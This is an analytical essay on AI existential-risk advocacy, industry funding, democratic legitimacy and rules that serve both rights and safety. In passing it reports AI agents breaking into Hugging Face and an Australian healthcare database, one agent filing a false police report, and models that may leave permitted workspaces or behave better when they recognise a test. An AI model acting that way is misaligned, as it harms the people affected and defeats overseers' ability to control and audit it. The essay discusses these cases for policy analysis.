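OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the main donors to Leading the Future, alongside Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The group fights the laws that follow from extinction warnings, and the AI industry's richest members would be unlikely to fund it if those warnings served the whole industry. The moat claim would predict opposition from Andreessen and Horowitz, who invest in many young companies, but not from Brockman.

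OpenAI says the network does not represent it, but Obsolete gives several reasons to doubt how separate the two are. The head of Build American AI, the network's sister organisation, referred to OpenAI as a funder in a text message to a journalist, which OpenAI denies. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, wrote that the company's chief lobbyist could shut the network down and invited people to correct him, but nobody did. Teddy Schleifer of the *New York Times* explained that giving in a "personal capacity" is attractive because a company can disown an executive's donation or take credit for it, as convenient.

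The same article reports that the journalist Taylor Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an industry watchdog, connected Build American AI to two accounts on X. One was called "Doomers are dumb". The other, "John Doomer", posted violent rhetoric in the voice of someone terrified of AI. If Lorenz and Johnston are right, people close to the industry's campaign were trying to make extinction warnings look stupid or dangerous, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that those warnings serve as advertising for the industry.

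### Is effective altruism too close to the companies?

Some of the harshest criticism comes from people who share the fear of extinction. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism cannot restrain AI companies because of its ties to them and its willingness to let AI inherit the future. Williams wants "humanists" to lead instead. The essay appeared in *AI Frontiers*, a magazine with ties to the Center for AI Safety. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, wrote in the same magazine that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for a universe full of blissful AIs.

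Critics inside the movement say that effective altruists who went to work for AI companies grew rich as the companies did, and now give to organisations that study, evaluate and criticise those companies. This can weaken scrutiny even if nobody is corrupt, because an evaluator may find it unpleasant to accuse old friends of recklessness, or unwise to offend the next large donor. Some members have given up on influencing companies from inside and donate to PauseAI, which campaigns in public for a halt.

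Amodei names METR as an example of an evaluator, but Karpf quotes the blogger SE Gyges, who says METR "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". That is true of any evaluator that relies on voluntary access, no matter how brave its staff are, though a law could require companies to give access.

The reaction to Anthropic's draft bill in October is evidence that financial ties have not silenced the safety camp. Hashim attacked the bill in Transformer, whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, stands to receive a good deal of money from Anthropic's staff. But Williams's charge is about stopping a company, which is harder than criticising a bill in a newsletter. The movement's people helped to build Anthropic on the theory that a careful company at the front of the field could get others to follow its example, so they would find it awkward to conclude that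 no company should be at the front.

### How far each claim holds

A company can believe a warning about a danger and also profit from the regulation the company proposes in response. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, came to support international limits on them in the 1980s, when it expected to sell the substitutes, and CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer. If an AI company would profit from a bill it proposes, that is a reason to read the bill closely, but it is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

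Of the three claims, the advertising claim is the weakest explanation of motive. Warnings do make the product sound powerful, and Anthropic kept preparing its stock-market listing while issuing them. But the warnings also invite regulation, and people on the industry's side have spent money to discredit them.

The claim that existential-risk advocacy protects leading AI companies from competition fails for 2024, when the largest companies opposed a bill that spared the smallest. The claim is stronger for Anthropic in 2026, because its proposals would burden its big rivals more than itself. A coordinated slowdown is the most serious case because it could lock in the leading companies' positions, especially if they were allowed to write the terms.

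The steering claim has the most support, although the evidence is more about what companies prefer than what extinction talk achieves. Musk endorsed Amodei's warning five months after Musk's company sued to stop Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination. The claim predicts this combination, although extinction warnings played no part in the lawsuit. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take long-term risks seriously but that extreme positions on superintelligence undermine effective governance. Anthropic's draft gives them some support, since discrimination is not among its three dangers. But the state laws it would override are about disclosure and incident reporting, so it would probably first override laws like SB 53, which existential-risk advocates had fought for, rather than a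 rejected applicant's right to sue for discrimination.

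## Is the advocates' influence undemocratic?

The influence of existential-risk advocates is undemocratic in some ways, but part of that charge also applies to their critics. The critics object that a small, wealthy and unrepresentative group decides which dangers governments take seriously, that outsiders cannot check the group's estimates of the danger, and that the threat of extinction can be used to justify secrecy and emergency powers. The first objection is weaker now that most Americans share the worry about AI, but it still applies to how governments chose their priorities in 2023. The second still holds because nobody has found a way for outsiders to check a probability of extinction.

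### A small group speaking for humanity

The fullest version of the objection came from inside the field. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021), then researchers at Oxford and Cambridge centres that study existential risk, argue that the field grew up around a "techno-utopian approach" made of three beliefs: that people should develop into more capable posthuman beings, that the best future contains the most total happiness, and that effects on the far future matter most. Few people hold all three. In a survey they cite, under a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broader family of views that includes the one about total happiness.

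These beliefs affect what counts as a disaster. As Cremer and Kemp read Bostrom's definition, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and equitably for another billion years but never made major technological progress.

Cremer and Kemp follow the political theorist Hélène Landemore in defining an elite as a group with decision-making power that a random draw from the population would be unlikely to produce. By 2021, Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, had cited the work of Toby Ord, and a think tank was passing researchers' advice to his government. This weakens the possible defence that researchers only offer ideas. The appointments to the British taskforce two years later weaken it further, although an elected government made them.

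Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular belief can be true. Their description of the advocates also fits less well in 2026, when the advocates include Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, neither of whom is a transhumanist.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, asked a similar question in the journal *Science* in 2023, under the title "AI safety on whose terms?". Lazar writes in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* that they argued against a narrowly technical approach and for "sociotechnical" safety, which considers a system together with the people and institutions around it. For example, you can't tell from a hiring model's error rate alone whether recruiters ever question its rankings.

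Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, tried to measure whose harms safety researchers study by using language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences. Only 11% of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, and none named Black communities. Among ethics papers, 78% mentioned such harm, but this contrast comes partly from the study's definitions, which assign most work on social bias to ethics. The classification also used only titles and abstracts. Just 28 safety papers covered controlling models, scheming, dangerous-capability tests or biological risk, while nearly three-quarters were about interpreting models, attacking them or training them to behave. Published safety research therefore gives little space to either discrimination or the catastrophes that advocates describe to governments.

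One argument for including more people comes from technical AI safety itself. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a talk by the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell at a Stanford meeting that Lazar co-organised. Hadfield-Menell and Simon Zhuang had proved that, under certain assumptions, a machine that maximises a score omitting something its owner values will eventually make the owner arbitrarily worse off, because it takes resources from whatever the score leaves out.

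Hadfield-Menell then applied the result to people. Suppose officials divide 100 inspectors equally among five kinds of AI harm, but judge success by a score that counts only four. To raise the score, they will keep moving inspectors until nobody works on the fifth harm. Its victims end up worse off than if the inspectors had stayed where they were. The proof assumes the interests are independent, so it may not apply if an inspector looking for one harm also finds another.

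### Estimates that outsiders cannot check

Even a representative group could mislead the public with bad numbers. Cremer and Kemp warn that a subjective guess stated as a probability looks scientific to laypeople. Their example is Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe, from all causes, within a century. The media repeatedly reported it as the chance of extinction, although Ord's definition also covers permanent collapse and dystopia.

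The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They accept that concrete evidence of the risk might come too late. But they argue that governments have to set priorities, and point out that governments don't worry much about an alien invasion.

Some advocates concede part of this. Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, want far more spending on AI safety, yet they acknowledge that machine-learning researchers' forecasts changed implausibly when a survey slightly reworded its questions. AI progress up to June 2022 was also generally faster than almost anyone had expected, and on two of four benchmarks, performance fell outside the range to which forecasters had given a 90% probability ten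 months earlier. If the estimates are unreliable, the true risk could be higher or lower than estimated, so governments can't treat it as zero.

The democratic problem is that so few people can credibly contradict an estimate. Scientists at rival institutions can check climate models, even though voters can't. Navaie's small sample of alignment papers suggested that AI safety has less of this outside scrutiny. Transformer quotes researchers who fear that studies of AI scheming will repeat the mistakes of ape-language research 50 years ago, when enthusiasts read too much into what they saw. Navaie proposes a code of research conduct that would let independent reviewers, regulators and affected communities inspect the evidence for a safety claim, while allowing researchers to hold back details that could help an attacker.

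### A tiny probability multiplied by a vast loss

Weak probability estimates are more troubling in expected-value calculations, because a large enough loss can outweigh almost any doubt about its probability. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10^16 people (ten million billion) could still live if humanity never leaves Earth. Suppose a government can afford only one of two programmes: enforcing rules on software that decides who gets medical care, which would certainly prevent 10,000 deaths, or funding AI research that lowers the chance of extinction by one in a billion.

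- Enforcement: 10,000 lives × 1 = 10,000 expected lives.
- Research: 10^16 lives × 10^-9 = 10^7, or ten million expected lives.

The research comes out a thousand times more valuable than the alternative. The two would still be equal if the research lowered the chance of extinction by only one in a trillion, an effect too small for any experiment to detect.

Philosophers call the willingness to act on such calculations "fanaticism". They illustrate it with Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger who says he is a wizard offers a man 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for his wallet. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but if the promised reward is big enough, handing over the wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

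On a rights-based view, the comparison is mistaken, because small benefits to many people can't add up to outweigh one person's serious claim. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped under equipment at a television station and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him only by interrupting a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon concludes that they must free him however many people are watching, because no viewer's complaint is as serious as his. By similar reasoning, a government may not deny a patient her care to make it very slightly more likely that future generations exist, because people who are never born have no complaint.

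Under this view, a government still cannot ignore a substantial risk of death to living people, since each of them also has a serious complaint. Many defenders of rights also allow exceptions to prevent a catastrophe. They can therefore dismiss a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction but would have to take a one-in-ten chance seriously.

### Advocates who count only the living

Bostrom relied openly on calculations of the first kind. In a passage quoted by Cremer and Kemp, he wrote that "even the tiniest reduction of existential risk" was worth more than saving a billion lives. Shulman and Thornley reject this as a basis for government policy, although both come from his intellectual circle. Shulman has advised Open Philanthropy, and Thornley was at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute.

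Shulman and Thornley describe what a government would have to do if it treated the absence of future generations as an overwhelming loss. It would cut pensions, many kinds of medical care and funding for parks, and it might build sealed colonies whose residents would train to restart civilisation. They call the policy "democratically unacceptable" because voters would not keep such a government in office.

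They count only people alive today. They calculate from Ord's estimates for AI, nuclear war and engineered pandemics that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They value a life at $11.8 million, in line with US government practice. A $400 billion package that cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point would then bring Americans about $8 trillion in benefits, 20 times its cost.

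On the same figures, the package would break even if it cut the risk by about one in 4,000. If it cut the risk by only one in a billion, it would save less than one American life on average. A tiny probability is no longer enough to justify the spending, so the argument now depends on the risk being substantial. Ord's estimate of a 10% risk from AI over a century is a judgement. He multiplies a 50% chance of human-level AI by a 20% chance that it ends in existential catastrophe. A sceptic who thinks the 20% is a thousand times too high can accept every other step and still refuse to spend much on reducing AI risk.

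Most of the warnings that reached the public in 2026 were about people now alive, including Hubinger's estimate of over 10% within a decade and Amodei's fear of an attack by AI agents within months. Druzin and colleagues are somewhere in between, because they want governments to act on an outcome that experts merely cannot rule out. Shulman and Thornley tell longtermists that the modest policy would reduce existential risk almost as much as the extreme one. Longtermism still helps to explain why many donors chose AI, but a voter can accept the argument about present lives without sharing the donors' reasons.

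### Emergency powers and secrecy

Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments might do once they believe the warnings. They describe a "Stomp Reflex", the habit of answering a threat with emergency powers that escape normal oversight and then become permanent. The US adopted the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance and detention, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Fear of nuclear war greatly increased military secrecy and left the US president with the power to order a nuclear attack alone. Governments that accepted these measures to prevent a war might accept worse ones to prevent extinction.

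The clearest example from existential-risk research is Bostrom's 2019 paper on the "vulnerable world", in which he asks what could protect civilisation if some invention made it easy to destroy. His answer includes constant worldwide surveillance, possibly with everyone wearing a "freedom tag" fitted with cameras and microphones. He proposes this only on the condition that such an invention exists, which he doesn't claim. But he published the paper in a policy journal, with a list of policy implications, and a government could use his argument for surveillance while ignoring that condition.

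AI policy has not gone that way so far. The advocates' main legislative success, California's SB 53, makes companies disclose more and protects whistleblowers. In 2021 Cremer and Kemp complained that researchers were hardly willing to consider stopping a dangerous technology, but the Future of Life Institute has since called for a ban on superintelligence.

Governments have nevertheless used wide discretion over AI, as the Trump administration did with Anthropic's Fable 5 and British ministers did with their safety institute. Wang adds that talk of an AI race with China lets governments present chip restrictions as safety measures, although rising tension with China could increase existential risk as much as reduce it. Governments can use existential-risk advocates' warnings in this way even if the advocates don't want emergency powers.

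### What the critics would do instead

Cremer and Kemp propose sending policies on existential risk to citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people hear evidence and deliberate, and then to the wider public for approval. They cite models in which a varied group of problem-solvers does better than a group of similar people who are each more accurate. However, assemblies depend on their briefings, so whoever chose the expert witnesses could still have undue influence. An assembly might also side with the advocates, since assemblies on climate change have recommended sweeping measures and experts often complain that the public is too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified crops.

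Other critics want people affected by AI to take part in safety work. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, argues that these people know things about a system's effects that technical documents leave out. Silva and Oduro want regulators and evaluators to be accountable to Black communities. Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask only that political discussions of AI safety include researchers who study social harms as well as those who study catastrophes.

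AI companies have tried some forms of participation themselves. Valenzuela and Harding describe a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a model. The model trained on the public's rules performed as well as one trained on the company's rules and was slightly less biased. Google DeepMind held focus groups with women and members of three ethnic minorities, but its researchers still turned the discussions into rules. People at the workshop questioned whether private companies should run such exercises, and *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) warns that they can be "democratic in name only". In both projects the public helped decide how a model should behave, but not whether the company should build it.

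*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment closer to policymaking, in which 746 people helped divide a budget for AI safety. Some joined a discussion with AI agents, some had an agent represent them in one, and others gave their views to a single AI system. Agents could make consultation much cheaper, but citizens would then depend on AI developers to represent them faithfully in decisions about those same developers.

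### How well the advocates' replies work

Advocates can reply that governments always rely on experts, and that somebody always pays them. The dispute over experts' role dates to the 1920s, when the American journalist Walter Lippmann doubted that citizens could master complicated public questions. The philosopher John Dewey answered that the person who wears a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if a shoemaker has to mend it. *Experimental Publics* applies their debate to generative AI, where a few companies have the resources to set the terms for everybody else. On Dewey's view, experts may be the right people to work out how to contain a dangerous model, but they have no special authority to decide which harms matter most.

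Civil-rights groups also depend on foundations and experts. Research institutes such as AI Now and Data & Society represent no more voters than a safety think tank does, so critics who work there can't object to funded expertise in itself. Some rights groups, however, answer to members or clients. ACLU members can leave, and a lawyer who sues for a rejected job applicant must follow the applicant's instructions, whereas an advocate who speaks for humanity has no client who can correct them.

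Public opinion is a better defence. Most Americans now tell pollsters that they share the worry, so an advocate who asks for stricter rules is not imposing a fringe view. But a legislator can't tell from that concern whether to choose audits, a ban or tougher enforcement against biased software. Current public concern also can't justify earlier government decisions, such as the agenda British ministers chose for Bletchley Park without a public mandate.

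Future people have no vote, and advocates argue that somebody should speak for them. Democracies can arrange this openly, as Wales has done with its Future Generations Commissioner, a post held since 2016 under a law passed by its elected assembly. A donor who takes on the same role has no such mandate, and future people can't dismiss him if he misjudges what they would want. They might care about inheriting fair courts and a free press as well as about being born. Shulman and Thornley accept a democratic limit on what is done for future people. They would like governments to build refuges that could help civilisation recover from a disaster, but only as far as longtermists can persuade people now alive to pay for them.

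## Can the same rules protect rights and reduce existential risk?

Some rules, including incident reporting and independent audits, can protect rights and reduce existential risk, but only if legislators write both aims into them. Other measures force a choice between the aims, because secrecy about dangerous models and close monitoring of computing can both restrict people's rights. Scholars have made at least four proposals for joining the aims, and each works better for one than for the other. In 2026, consumer, child-safety and digital-rights groups also began to use AI companies' own warnings against the companies.

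### Four ways to join the aims

*Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (Bajgar and Horenovsky, 2022) proposes designing AI systems to respect negative rights, which forbid interference with a person, such as the right to life and the right not to be tortured. People disagree about values, so telling an AI system to follow "human values" gives it little guidance, but most governments accept certain negative rights. Courts already decide whether particular actions violate these rights. An AI system could therefore learn to predict how a court would judge each of its plans, and drop any plan that was too likely to violate a right.

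The system would also lose more points, on average, for riskier plans. Suppose it can earn at most 100 points for its task, and its designers will tolerate a 1-in-1,000 chance of a violation. The penalty for a violation must then be at least 100 ÷ 0.001 = 100,000 points. A plan with a 1% chance of a violation would lose 1,000 points on average, so it would never be worth carrying out. Bajgar and Horenovsky's formula instead divides by the probability that the system respects the right, which seems to be a slip. Dividing by 0.999 gives a penalty of about 100 points, and the same plan would lose only about one point on average.

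They admit that they assume future systems can foresee the effects of their actions, and that they offer no concrete technical solution. When they tried GPT-3, an early language model, it correctly identified pushing users towards conspiracy videos to make their clicks more predictable as a violation of freedom of thought. Getting a model to recognise a violation now looks easier than getting it not to commit one. Any leading model can explain that breaking into a company's computers is illegal, but OpenAI's agents still broke into Hugging Face.

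The proposal would also do little at first for a rejected job applicant. Bajgar and Horenovsky would start with the most widely accepted rights, and would not require every AI system to fulfil positive rights, which entitle people to receive something, such as an explanation from the bank.

Druzin and colleagues place the duty on governments. Their argument has four steps:

1. Experts disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but generally accept that the risk is not zero.
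2. The precautionary principle, which lawyers know mainly from environmental law, is a general principle of international law.
3. The right to life obliges states to protect people from threats, as well as not to kill them.
4. States must therefore regulate AI to reduce the risk of extinction, even without scientific certainty.

The second step is the weakest, as Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact legal meaning. Courts have also tended to require more than a possibility of harm. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the police must act if they know, or ought to know, of a "real and immediate risk" to an identified person's life. An extinction risk of unknown size and date does not fit that test well. A court that accepted the whole argument would still have to decide whether audits were enough or the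 state had to ban something. But a government that accepted such a duty under the right to life would find it hard to deny its duties under the right to privacy, which the European Court also requires states to protect actively.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) questions the division between present harm and existential risk. Most accounts describe a "decisive" catastrophe, in which a superintelligence causes one sudden disaster. Kasirzadeh adds an "accumulative" path, in which smaller harms weaken institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

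In her example, set in 2040, years of manipulation, surveillance, job losses and discriminatory profiling have left people distrustful and governments weak. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust hinders efforts to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into wars. In this scenario, a privacy law passed in 2026 would also have been a safety measure.

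Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But those economies recovered, so the example also supports the objection. She also leaves open how to measure accumulating harm or tell when it is close to a dangerous threshold. Without such a measure, it is hard to say whether biased hiring software contributes anything to the catastrophe in her scenario, which the cyberattack might have caused anyway. If a right deserves protection only because violating it could bring down civilisation, a small minority may get no protection.

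Stix and Maas (2021) argue in *Bridging the Gap* that the two camps can cooperate without settling their disagreements. They borrow the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law, where people often accept the same rule for different reasons. The drafters of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did this in 1948. Such an agreement makes sense when a problem is urgent and nobody is likely to resolve the underlying dispute soon. They suggest four subjects for one: norms for publishing risky research, military AI, disinformation, and technology that lets authorities control what people see and believe.

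They argue from history that divided experts lose influence. A public quarrel in 2003 hurt nanotechnology, whereas biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 agreed on standards for genetic engineering. Their three historical cases illustrate the claim but don't test it. They acknowledge that such agreements can break down when circumstances change, or cut short a debate that would have produced a better policy. An agreement can also be worded so vaguely that it commits nobody to anything. This is a real danger with "independent audits", since one supporter may mean testing AI systems for knowledge of biological weapons and another may mean checking who gets hired when employers use them.

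### How separately the researchers publish

Safety and ethics researchers may not notice that they mean different things, because they seem to work together rarely. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, and fewer than 10% of those they kept used the vocabulary of both fields.

Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations were within one field, compared with about 50% if the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors had chosen partners at random. But the 83.1% seems to cover only specialists, leaving out the many authors who had used both vocabularies. Their separate figures of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors combine to give 83.1% if the count ignores authors who used both.

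Other measures also suggest a split between the fields, but less strongly. Chains of up to five collaborations connect 16.9% of the possible pairs of safety and ethics authors, compared with 21.5% when authors are labelled at random. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest paths between the fields. With random labels the figure is still 53%, so most of that concentration would exist without any split. Their data omit journals and preprints, and can't show who reads whose work.

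### The alliances of 2026

Existential-risk and rights campaigners have joined forces more visibly. On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in a San Francisco court, asking a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (ABC News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). One plaintiff, the Alliance for Secure AI, belongs to the existential-risk camp, while another, the consumer group Public Citizen, also wants civil-rights protection against biased algorithms in housing and hiring. The other two are the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the Irreplaceable Education Fund.

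The nonprofits suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets plaintiffs challenge business practices that break other laws. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful, including developing superintelligence and AI that improves itself. The plaintiffs say the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as their computer systems.

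Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with incidents from the previous months, in which AI agents got into an Australian government healthcare database without permission and one sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs then quote the companies' leaders, including Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They add that Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might not be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

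The non-profits must show that they lost money or property, and they say they had to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in 2023, in a doctors' association's case against the insurer Aetna. Winning the freeze will be harder. A chief executive's forecast doesn't prove that a product breaks the law now, and a judge may think that only a legislature should halt an industry. No court had ruled when Bot Mutiny reported on the case. The statute does not let private plaintiffs collect damages, so even a complete victory would not compensate anyone harmed by a model.

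Similar legal tools can also address present harms. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* describes the state's suit against OpenAI under consumer-protection and public-nuisance law. The state alleges, among other things, that ChatGPT made minors addicted and collected their data without parental oversight.

Fight for the Future, which campaigns against AI surveillance and warfare, took the danger seriously but distrusted the people who warned of it. In *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously*, a statement of 14 September 2026, its director, Evan Greer, called unregulated AI "an existential threat to human rights and liberty, if not humanity itself". Greer wants Congress to listen to independent experts and the communities most affected, and to address both existing and future harm. Greer also wants rules that don't undermine open-source models or entrench the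 largest companies. Protecting open-source models could divide the alliance, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it.

Opponents of data centres have borrowed from existential-risk advocates too. *AI Data Center Moratorium* (Office of Senator Sanders), the text of a bill to halt their construction, quotes both the 2023 letter calling for a pause and the later call to prohibit superintelligence. The day after the non-profits sued, *It's Time to Slam the Brakes on Advanced AI* (Schlosberg and Jones, 2026) called for a halt on behalf of the environmental group Food & Water Watch. These are the kind of agreement Stix and Maas had in mind, and they could prove just as brittle. A voter worried about her water supply and one worried about loss of control can both support a moratorium, but only the first would be satisfied if companies trained more dangerous models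 in the data centres they already have.

### Measures that serve both aims

| Measure | Use against catastrophe | Use for rights | What the law needs to serve both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Warns regulators when a model escapes control | Reveals patterns that no single applicant can see | A definition of "incident" that includes discrimination as well as deaths and damage |
| Independent audits | Find dangerous abilities before release | Find unequal treatment before anyone applies | Tests for both, on the model and on the products built with it |
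| Whistleblower protection | Lets staff report hidden dangers | Lets staff report biased results that a company has ignored | Protection for reports of either, including dangers that are still legal |
| Liability | Makes carelessness expensive | Pays injured people | A right to sue, and access to the evidence |

Connecticut has put some rules of both kinds in a single statute. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity and Reactions From the Trump Administration* describes a law, signed in May 2026, that protects frontier-model whistleblowers and regulates AI tools used in employment.

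Of the four, liability is the most uneven in how well it protects rights and reduces existential risk. It works well for a rejected applicant, who can sue and collect damages. It does less to deter a company from risking a catastrophe, because the company can't pay more than it owns and its insurers may not be able to cover the rest.

### Measures that conflict

The two aims conflict most directly over secrecy. A developer that published exactly how its model helped design a pathogen might teach someone to make one. But an applicant rejected by a screening tool needs the tool's selection rates to prove discrimination, and a company allowed to withhold "sensitive" test results has a reason to label embarrassing ones sensitive. Legislators can reduce the conflict by requiring companies to give regulators all of this information and to publish everything except the details that would help an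 attacker.

Monitoring computing threatens privacy more as AI training methods improve. To enforce a limit on training, a government would need cloud companies to identify their customers and report large training runs. At California's threshold of 10^26 operations, this would affect only a few companies. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same abilities by a factor of 1,000, officials would have to monitor everyone who used 10^23 operations or more. That could include universities and small firms, and the government would then be able to follow their research.

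Federal override of state law is a conflict that Congress could avoid, by replacing only the state rules for which it supplies a substitute.

### What one audit would have to test

Suppose a state requires an independent audit of every frontier model and of every hiring tool built on one. To serve both aims, the auditors would need to answer four questions:

1. Can the model plan a serious cyberattack or help to make a biological weapon, and how often do attackers get past its safeguards?
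2. Does the model stay within its permissions when it has a chance to get round them?
3. Does the model score two CVs differently when only the name suggests a different sex or ethnicity?
4. Does the finished tool, with the bank's own instructions, select equally qualified groups at different rates?

The last question needs a separate test, because the model's developer doesn't know what the bank will ask for. The auditors could do much of this work with invented CVs, without collecting anyone's personal data.

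Auditors can learn much more about discrimination than about catastrophe from the same number of trials. If the tool selects 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women, chance alone would produce so large a gap less than once in a million audits. If the auditors give the model 1,000 opportunities to leave its permitted workspace and it takes none of them, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a model given a million such opportunities a day by companies would break out about 3,000 times a day. The model might also behave better than usual if it recognised the test. The auditors would therefore need other evidence to assess the risk of catastrophe, such as records of how the model behaved during training and inside the company.

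The auditors also have to consider the two kinds of test together. Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark on which a model must both resist jailbreaks (attempts to talk it out of its safeguards) and treat groups fairly. Suppose a developer tightens a filter so that jailbreaks succeed 1% of the time instead of 10%, but the new filter wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests in standard English and 12% of those in African-American English. A security test alone would show only the improvement. Averaging the scores would also hide the problem, since a model with 99 for security and 85 for fairness would average 92 and pass a mark of 90. The law would therefore have to set a separate pass mark for each.

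The law would also have to specify what happens when a system fails a test. A model that failed either of the first two tests should stay unreleased until its developer had fixed it, while the bank should not be allowed to use a biased tool even if the underlying model were safe. The auditors would publish the selection and refusal rates, which applicants could use in court, and give working attack methods only to the regulator. If the law only required developers to "assess serious risks", a developer could decide that discrimination was not one of them, as providers can under the EU's Code of Practice.
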